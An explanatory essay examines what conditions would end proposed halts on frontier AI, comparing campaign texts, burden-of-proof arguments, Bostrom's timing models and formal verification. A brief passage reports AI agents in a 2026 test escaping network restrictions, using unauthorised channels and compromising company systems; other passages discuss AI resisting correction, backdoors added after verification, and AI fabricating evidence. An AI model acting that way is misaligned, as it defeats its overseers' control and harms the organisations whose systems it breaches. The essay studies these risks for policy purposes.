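# Halting frontier AI until it is proven safe: what proof could end the halt

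## What the demand says

Since 2023, several campaign groups have demanded that companies stop building more powerful artificial intelligence and resume only once somebody has shown that it is safe. One of the most visible is PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. The condition for resuming gets less public attention than the call to stop, although it decides how long the stop would last, and the campaigns have set different conditions.

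The demand concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the work of building more capable ones. Today these systems are mostly the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line but train the model, using an algorithm that processes large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Campaigners want to stop training above a certain scale, which they often express in parameters or in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic steps), but they do not usually ask for existing systems to be switched off. The group Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco in July 2026, would leave present systems in use and move researchers to narrower applications and safety work, according to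 Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

Many campaigners most fear loss of control, meaning an AI system capable enough to pursue aims that people did not intend and to resist correction. The alignment problem is the task of making a system pursue what people do intend. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. In a press release for a London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a standard AI textbook, who saw "a trajectory towards a loss of control". Russell added that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies build a superintelligence. That range is his summary of other people's opinions, and no one can measure the probability itself.

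Campaigners can also point to an internal test in July 2026. Yeni Şafak reported that AI agents in the test got round network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is good evidence that developers' present safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that people would lose control of AI permanently.

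### Dates and conditions

A moratorium is a halt that a law or treaty imposes on an activity, meant to end on a set date or once some condition holds. If a company chooses to stop training, that is a pause rather than a moratorium. The lifting condition is what must be true, or what somebody must decide, before the halt ends.

A six-month halt ends on a known date even if researchers have learned nothing by then, so it may end too early. A halt that runs until a condition is met may never end. Somebody also has to judge whether the condition has been met, and others may dispute that judgment. A legislator could also combine the two by setting a minimum term and then keeping the halt in place until the condition is met.

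Conditions for lifting a halt come in two kinds. A substantive condition requires a fact about the world, such as that the system is safe or that researchers have solved alignment, while a procedural condition requires an official act, such as an agency issuing rules or a parliament voting. It is easy to check whether an agency has issued rules, but it may issue them while the systems remain dangerous. "The system is safe" describes what people care about but doesn't specify who decides whether it is true. Bills and treaty drafts can hardly work without a procedural condition, because officials have to apply them. Campaigners writing for the public don't have this constraint and have mostly written substantive conditions.

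### Three wordings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, made the first widely noticed demand of this sort. Its open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, has since gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

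FLI called on laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. These protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase describes how good the protocols should be, and nothing in the letter makes the end of the pause depend on completing them. The pause was to last "at least" six months, with no maximum, and FLI did not say whether training could resume after six months without the protocols.

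Another sentence in the letter comes closer to a condition. Developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks "manageable", and the confidence should rise with the size of the possible effects. This allows some risk, so it is a milder demand than safety beyond reasonable doubt. The footnote to "beyond reasonable doubt" is milder too. FLI cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, as legal precedent. Under those principles, AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a known but tolerable danger could meet that standard, because "unreasonable" describes the risk rather than the doubt about safety.

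Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which leaned towards a pause with a fixed end date. The FAQs described a pause of "6 months", omitting the letter's "at least", and said that the amount of computation in a training run could serve as a proxy for a system's power. FLI mainly hoped that rival companies would use the time to coordinate. It conceded that the letter's wider reforms, such as new regulators and liability for harm, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but did not conclude that the pause should last longer too. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a fair reply for a halt with an end date, but it does not support a halt of unknown length. No leading laboratory paused. A year later, FLI wrote that regulation had made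 progress but that the technology had advanced faster.

The 9 October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal (PauseAI, 2024) set no end date. It called for a pause on training models that surpass GPT-4, to last "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Because no country or company will willingly fall behind its rivals for long, the group wants a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency similar to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear programmes.

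PauseAI's proposal sets two thresholds. The agency would have to approve every training run above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. Under a stricter rule, governments should allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if "their safety can be guaranteed". A model falls under this rule if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The two parameter thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and PauseAI does not specify what developers must show to win approval for a run between them.

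Public release has a separate condition, that "no dangerous capabilities are present". Independent red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, would look for such capabilities. The list of these capabilities may change as AI improves. PauseAI warns that such evaluations cannot be fully relied on, but does not say what else would be needed.

PauseAI writes that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Even if people can build safe, controllable AI, PauseAI says they should build and deploy it only under strong democratic control, since a superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control. This requirement is separate from safety, so a perfectly safe superintelligence controlled by one company would not meet it. But the proposal does not define democratic control, and a vote in a national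 parliament, a decision of a UN body or a citizens' assembly might each be said to qualify.

A mirror copy of PauseAI's site preserves a later version of the proposal, dated 4 February 2025. PauseAI (2025) asks for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". This version drops the comparison with GPT-4 and sets the third threshold at an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, so the threshold barely changed. The leading models have long since passed it, so the pause would cover new models that only match those already on sale, as well as any stronger ones.

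Between the two versions, PauseAI also came to think that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too open to vetoes. It asked for a faster process that would involve both the United States and China and that no single country could block. The condition for lifting the pause did not change. Developers or somebody else must still be able to guarantee safety, and the sentence about never allowing training is unchanged. "Temporary" therefore expresses what the campaigners hope for, and a few lines later they allow for the pause being permanent. That passage is the best textual support for the charge that the demand amounts to a permanent ban.

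Some critics object that researchers learn how to make AI safe partly by building it. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that this is one reason to have a way to approve certain training runs, but says nobody should press "play" as long as people do not know how to build safe AI. This answer works well enough below the stricter threshold. Above it, the word "guaranteed" makes the difficulty worse. If experimental runs need a guarantee of safety, they cannot provide the knowledge required to give one. They might instead be allowed to go ahead on something less than a guarantee, but PauseAI has not defined what that would be.

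The shortest of the three texts is the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI launched in October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", "not lifted before" two conditions are met. One is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep the technology under control, and the other is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatories in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and FLI's own count later passed 134,000.

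The newsletter's headline calls the proposal a moratorium, and it is one in the sense given above, since governments would enforce the prohibition until certain conditions hold. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell, who signed the proposal, as denying that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describing it as a requirement of adequate safety measures. His distinction is understandable, since people don't normally think of a rule against selling untested medicines as a halt to medicine.

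The statement is less clear than the other two texts about what it would stop. It sets no threshold in parameters or FLOP, and FLI defined superintelligence in two ways. The press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble, as reproduced in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A halt based on the first definition would take effect earlier. Under either definition, a company training its next frontier model could maintain that it is developing a better product, not superintelligence, and the statement gives no criterion for showing otherwise.

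The first condition, scientific consensus, is substantive, but it concerns scientists' opinions and only indirectly any machine. FLI's press release turns it into a condition on the technology itself, paraphrasing the demand as a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". The signatories Hardin quotes add standards of their own, and they signed the same sentence with very different expectations about the end of the halt. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, wants science to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, would hold the technology back until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. He specifies who has to know, which the statement does not. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that superintelligence would "by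 definition" be a power beyond human understanding and control. If he is right, the first condition can never properly be met.

The table sets the three texts side by side. "Blank" marks a question that a text leaves unanswered.

| Question | Letter, March 2023 | PauseAI proposal, 2024 and 2025 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of general AI above any of three thresholds | Development of superintelligence |
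| Who must show safety? | Blank for any given system; laboratories and independent experts write the protocols | Blank | Blank |
| What must they show? | That systems following the protocols are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt"; no stated link to the end of the pause | That safety "can be guaranteed"; also strong democratic control | Broad scientific consensus on safe and controllable development; also strong public buy-in |
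| Who judges? | Outside experts audit the protocols; blank for the end of the pause | An international agency approves training runs; blank for democratic control | Blank |
| What if nobody ever shows it? | Blank | Training never resumes | The prohibition stays, by implication |

The second row contains the least information. None of the three texts explicitly requires developers to supply the evidence, though each group may expect them to, as the makers of drugs and aircraft do.

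### Four phrases that ask for different things

In its headline, PauseAI calls for a pause until people know how to build AI safely. That knowledge is a skill that belongs to a profession and covers a type of machine, so a company could have full access to it and still botch a particular model. Aircraft engineers, for example, know how to build safe airliners, but an airliner still crashes once in a while. Once people had this knowledge for AI, the pause as a whole would end. In the treaty measures further down, PauseAI asks for a safety guarantee for each system that someone proposes to train, so the question would come up again with every new one.

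The more natural reading of PauseAI's "guarantee" is the literal one, which leaves no room for failure. PauseAI might mean something weaker, as a shop does when it guarantees a washing machine by promising to replace it if it breaks. But a promise of compensation would be useless after the accident PauseAI has in mind, which is one that kills everyone.

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from the criminal trial. Courts that apply it sometimes convict innocent people, but lawyers do not conclude from this that the standard was never met. It describes the state of mind of someone who has weighed the evidence, so a person or group, such as a jury, has to apply it. FLI's letter does not name anyone to decide about the end of the pause. Consensus depends on how many qualified people agree and how firmly.

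A system can meet one of these standards without meeting another. Suppose a small team finds a sound proof that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, but almost no one else can follow the proof yet. The system's safety is then guaranteed without a consensus. Or suppose nearly every specialist agrees that a project will go safely, and they are all mistaken. The project then meets the statement's first condition even though it is unsafe. In a third case, auditors spend two years testing a model that follows good protocols and find nothing wrong. A careful person might have no reasonable doubt left, although no one could guarantee anything about what the model will do in circumstances the auditors did not think of.

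A literal guarantee requires the most certainty. The other three standards can't be neatly ranked, because they measure a skill, a juror's confidence and the spread of opinion in a field, and any of these can be high while another is low.

The demands also differ in whether they imply that the halt must end. "Until we know" suggests that it ends once we know. "Only if" and "not lifted before" rule out an early end but don't require anyone to end the halt afterwards. A government could accept the Statement on Superintelligence, see both of its conditions met, and keep the prohibition in force without contradicting the text.

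### London, November 2026

The wording is looser at protests. At the London march of February 2026, PauseAI demanded that the chief executives of AI companies publicly support a pause "in principle" rather than begin one. This meant that they would accept a pause if every other player paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored compliance. Those are conditions for starting a halt. The press release for the march described PauseAI UK as an advocate of a global pause on frontier research "until we know how to build powerful AI safely". That wording drops democratic control as a condition for resuming, although the release still lists it among PauseAI's general aims. "Research" also covers much more than training runs above a threshold.

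Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), based on AFP reporting, describes a gathering of about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 November 2026 for another group, Stop the AI Race. The group wanted the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The report mentions no condition for ending the ban, whereas in July the group had called for a temporary halt.

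A week later, on Saturday 21 November, PauseAI UK led hundreds of people from near the BBC in central London to Downing Street. Some placards read "Just don't build AGI", according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly the human level, and that demand includes no condition for lifting the halt. The speakers asked for less, urging the government to prepare stricter rules, as Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported. A 33-year-old marcher who gave his name only as Chris came closest to the text of PauseAI's proposal. He wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people can do it safely, Yeni Şafak reported, but he didn't mention a guarantee or anyone who would judge whether that point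 had come.

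## Who must prove safety, and how sure they must be

When there is little evidence about safety, two rules can decide whether a halt ends. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. Courts fix both before a trial starts. In England and the United States, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who sues over a broken contract usually only has to show that their account is more likely true than not.

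Suppose auditors study a new AI model and judge it 70 percent likely to be safe. If the standard is "more likely than not", the developer wins no matter who bears the burden of proof, because 70 percent is enough to prove safety and 30 percent is too little to prove danger. If the standard is 95 percent, neither side can prove its case, so the halt continues if the developer had to prove safety and ends if critics had to prove danger. At that standard, the outcome depends on who bears the burden whenever the probability of safety is between 5 and 95 percent. The estimates of extinction risk that Russell cited, 10 to 50 percent, fall well inside this range.

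Under PauseAI's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence, the halt continues if nobody produces evidence, so the burden of proof in effect falls on whoever wants to build. FLI's 2023 letter puts the burden on whoever wants a longer pause, at least if six months was the full term, because training would then resume by default.

### Why developers, and why not

A company that decides to train a more capable model creates the risk and expects to profit from the model, while most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no say in the decision. The company also has the model's parameters, the training data and the results of its own tests, so an outsider who had to prove danger would need access that only the company can grant. If the company bears the burden of proving safety, it has a reason to look for evidence and hand it over. Drug makers and nuclear reactor operators already carry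 such a burden, though the law does not require them to guarantee safety.

The harm from too little caution may also be irreversible. A commenter on the blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* argued that people who had been too cautious would have "a thousand years" to change course, whereas nobody could correct a failure that killed everyone.

The main argument on the other side is that delay also leads to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many readers to the dangers of superintelligence, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that a superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. The death of an 80-year-old during the halt is as irreversible as any other loss. The daily figure is an upper limit on the deaths caused by each day of delay, since even a very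 good medical technology would take time to reach everyone and would not prevent every death.

A halt might also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but that a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse), such as those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. On his account, delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it otherwise. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we can't use this argument to decide who should bear the burden of proof unless we already have a view about how the two compare.

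Developers could also object that they would have to prove a negative. This is a better objection to a very high standard of proof than to putting the burden of proof on developers, because a company may be able to show that a disaster is improbable even though it can't show that one is impossible.

### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmentalists have argued about the same two rules for decades, as forms of the precautionary principle. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

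Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the proponent of a potentially harmful activity should bear the burden of proof, rather than the public. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. On the strictest reading, the activity must stop until its proponent has shown that it is harmless. PauseAI's demand that safety be "guaranteed" is close to this reading.

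The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that the strong form is incoherent because it forbids every option, including inaction. If a country bans nuclear power because reactors might melt down, it may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who keeps an insufficiently tested drug off the market protects some patients but lets others die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the dangers. Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid both training a superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and the halt, during which people might die in a pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped.

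Defenders of precaution can reply that this symmetry doesn't hold for irreversible harm, because people can still choose to build AI after a year's halt but can't undo an extinction. Waiting keeps the option to build open, which is valuable when people expect to learn something useful in the meantime. Sunstein himself accepted narrower precautionary principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, provided that regulators also count the harms the precautions might cause.

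I think this reply refutes the claim that the two sides are exactly balanced, but a government can't use it to work out how much a delay is worth.

 

### From the stakes to a threshold

A simple calculation ties the amount of proof to what is at stake. Let B be the benefit if a superintelligence turns out well and L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both measured against never building one. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe. On average, proceeding then yields

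(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

Never proceeding yields zero, so proceeding is better only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit, the limit is 1 percent, and developers would have to show that safety is more than 99 percent likely. The standard of proof follows from the stakes, and the same reasoning applies to criminal trials. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A juror who took this ratio literally would convict only if the probability of guilt were above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

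A literal guarantee requires p to be zero, which the formula gives only if the benefit is zero or the loss is infinite. Some people do regard extinction as infinitely bad. But then any option with the slightest chance of extinction is infinitely bad too, including a halt during which a pandemic might kill everyone, so Sunstein's objection applies again in full.

People will also disagree about B and L. The founder of an AI company may expect wealth and fame from a success on top of what everyone else gains, which makes the founder's B larger and raises the risk the founder will accept. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should gamble even more. This is a good reason not to let developers set the standard they have to meet.

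### How long to wait

Even when proceeding beats never proceeding, proceeding later may be better still. Suppose research cuts p at a rate r a year, while each year of delay shrinks the value of both outcomes by a fraction d, perhaps because people die in the meantime or because they care less about distant events. Waiting a little longer then costs d[B − p(B + L)] a year in postponed value and gains rp(B + L) a year in reduced risk. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when

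p = dB/((r + d)(B + L)),

and this is the best moment to proceed. If the risk starts at p₀, above that level, the wait lasts ln(p₀/p)/r years.

In this example, L = 99B, d = 2 percent, r = 10 percent and the risk starts at 10 percent. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Proceeding at once would have an expected loss of 9B. After about 23 years, the risk falls to the 1 percent limit, where proceeding is exactly as good as never proceeding. The best time to proceed is after about 41 years, when the risk has fallen to about 0.17 percent.

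The next table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies only the speed of safety research.

| Yearly fall in risk (r) | Risk at the best moment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% limit, never reached | Endless |
| 1% | 0.67% | 271 years |
| 5% | 0.29% | 71 years |
| 10% | 0.17% | 41 years |
| 20% | 0.09% | 24 years |

With r = 0, the risk stays at 10 percent and never falls to the 1 percent limit, so the wait never ends. Critics can use this result to call the demand a permanent ban. The cost of delay matters less in this example. Raising d from 2 to 10 percent shortens the wait only from 41 years to about 30, because the risk still has to fall below 1 percent first.

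The model has a single decision-maker, while in reality several companies and countries are competing. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10 percent risk, and if it waits, a reckless rival will go ahead at 20 percent. Both risks far exceed the 1 percent limit, but the careful developer's is lower, so it makes things worse if it alone waits. However, every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, and if they all do, nobody waits. The treaty PauseAI demands could solve this problem, but only if it bound everyone who could build such a system.

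The formula also requires a value for p, which nobody knows. It requires r to stay constant, but safety research might slow down during a halt if researchers need more capable systems to study, or speed up if companies move staff and computers to it. The model treats never building as risk-free, which leaves out the other existential risks that McAleese describes.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom reaches far higher limits by measuring the stakes in years of life. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everyone immediately. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means that only the interests of existing people count.

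Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below about 97 percent. In the formula above, B is 1,360 years and L is 40, so the limit is 1,360/1,400. This is higher than the 1 percent limit in the illustrative case only because Bostrom's benefit is 34 times the loss, whereas the loss in that case was 99 times the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, his limit would fall to 33 percent.

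Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97 percent risk, because waiting may be better. His basic waiting model uses the same mathematics as the one above, with the yearly death rate of 1 in 40 as the harm from delay. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. With no safety progress, it is best to launch at once for every starting risk he lists up to 95 percent, and never to launch at 99 percent.

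*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then refines the model by assuming that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that each additional year of a very long life is worth a little less than the one before. The table gives the results for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Risk at the start | Wait in the basic model | Wait in the refined model | Risk at launch in the refined model |
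|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 5.0% |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |

The waits in the table are fairly short, but they end while the chance that everyone dies is still about one in five, which no campaigner would call proof of safety. Waits can be much longer when progress is slower. In the refined model, an 80 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year justifies waiting almost 32 years.

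In a further version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, by 70 percent a year for the next few months, by 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after AGI arrives lasts about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to AGI, then perhaps pause before using it fully. PauseAI wants to stop much earlier. Bostrom's advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than measures, and on people keeping control of the system while they study it.

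Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, and the best plan then has no fixed date. Decision-makers launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly, much as they would under a substantive lifting condition. The tests he imagines are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He allows that a rule permitting AGI only once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he expects sensible criteria to be hard to specify precisely enough. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

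### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to leaving out future people. Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on them, and in a 2003 paper he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

The limit depends heavily on this choice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that without superintelligence the population would stay at its present size for another 10,000 years. Extinction would then mean 10,000 years of life lost for every person now alive, counting the lives of later generations, instead of 40. If B stays at 1,360 years, the limit falls from 97 to about 12 percent. If humanity would last a million years instead, it falls to about 0.14 percent. The limit would be higher if superintelligence also improved the lives of later generations, because B would grow too.

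Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 50 percent chance of killing everyone then counts the same as the certain death of half the population. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival will think the gamble is worse, because the surviving half could still have descendants.

Another objection, which commenters credit to Jan Kulveit, is that living people have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as that their children live happily or that the world doesn't end. Haggstrom agrees, and adds that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not call the person-affecting stance correct and was examining one component of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that concern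 for children favours later dates while concern for parents favours earlier ones. His reply addresses the point about families but not the wish for humanity to survive, which he left for possible future work.

Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take the paper as advice despite its caveats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter Import AI (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the line below the heading, Clark does mention that pausing near the end might make sense, but he also calls it risky.

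Researchers might also find an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, and people could then wait for safer AI with much less risk of dying first. Bostrom accepts this, and says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he considers it more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

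## Mathematical proof of safety

PauseAI's word "guaranteed", taken literally, requires a proof. Computer scientists prove things about programs using a method called formal verification. They start with a program and a specification, which states precisely what the program must do or must never do. They then write a proof that the program meets the specification, in steps small enough for a computer to check. Nobody needs to trust the proof's author, because a faulty step fails the check.

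A test covers one input, while a proof covers every input in a given range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as a formula. For a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a required property ψ of the output, the verifier must establish that

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the rule. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the rule holds.

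### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny neural network helps to keep a car in its lane. The input x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. The output y is the size of the steering correction in degrees. The network has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. An engineer could try a thousand positions without finding a violation, but infinitely many others would remain untested.

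The way to look for a proof with the least computation is to pass the whole range of inputs through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method allows a and b to both be 1 at once, although a is positive only on the right of the lane and b only on the left.

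The verifier can get a tighter result by splitting the range at zero. If x is zero or more, b is zero and y equals a, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and y equals b, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the specification holds at every position in the range.

The proof does not cover a car two metres from the centre, where y is 2. It also doesn't show that the car is safe within the range. The specification doesn't mention direction, so a car that always steered away from the centre would satisfy it. The sensor might also report the wrong position, or the network in the car might differ from the one in the proof. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which a compiler, the software that translates a program for the hardware, adds malicious behaviour to a network after someone has proved it clean.

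### The largest networks so far

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of neurons. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers rule out most combinations in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

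Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Researchers most often study local robustness. For an image classifier, this means that the answer stays the same if every pixel of a given picture changes by no more than a small amount. Each picture needs its own proof. The tools can contain bugs, and the organisers awarded 10 points for a correct answer but deducted 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen and colleagues write that, despite years of progress, neural network verification "remains an open problem".

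According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, verifiers run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful beyond roughly 10 million parameters. This is a rule of thumb, because the difficulty also depends on the range of inputs. Several teams in the 2025 competition entered their tools for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Proofs for a network of that size can be feasible if only a few pixels may change. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's parameters between two processors to save memory and completed a proof for a classifier that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. PauseAI's stricter rule applies from 10^12 parameters, about 100,000 times the 10 million limit.

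Language models are even harder to verify because they can receive so many possible texts. A model that uses 50,000 word fragments has about 10^47 possible prompts of only ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treated the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case. A proof becomes feasible only if the allowed prompts follow a pattern that the verifier can exploit.

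The most advanced result of this kind is modest. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof, at the scale of the 2019 model GPT-2, that a mechanism closes quotation marks correctly for a stated set of prompts. The researchers built the mechanism themselves instead of finding it in the original model, and they found a counterexample outside that set of prompts.

Verification works much better for ordinary software that engineers write with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, systems with verified parts, including one on a helicopter that can carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers.

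### "The only path"

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of FLI, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to extend this success to advanced AI. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, proposes that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they obey agreed rules. An untrustworthy AI could write both the program and the proof, because people would only have to trust the checker. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and one existing checker is only 300 lines of code.

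Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof of safety is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this theorem and the fact that computers have a finite number of possible states, they conclude that if there is no proof that a system obeys a safety rule, there is some way for the system to break it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it. They consider weaker evidence insufficient because a clever adversary can fabricate evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood.

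The argument's weak point is the step from "there is a way" to "an AI may find it". An attacker could guess a 256-bit cryptographic key, so nobody can prove that guessing will fail. But the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10^77, and banks reasonably rely on such keys. A safety rule might likewise be breakable only by an input that no AI could find in the lifetime of the universe. The argument also shows only that a proof exists for a system that can never break the rule, and that proof may be too long for anyone to find.

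Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then turn those methods into ordinary code with a proof attached. One option is for an AI to explain its own methods in code, but they worry that this might require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late. A ban on training more capable models might also delay the tool needed to end the halt. The other option is for separate AI tools to extract the methods by examining the network from outside. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that develops such tools, has made progress, but no one has converted a frontier model into verified code.

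### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader group, including Tegmark and Omohundro as well as Bengio and Russell, took up the idea the following year. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), they write that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety.

Their framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier guarantees that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

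| Part | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
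| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated attempts to make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |
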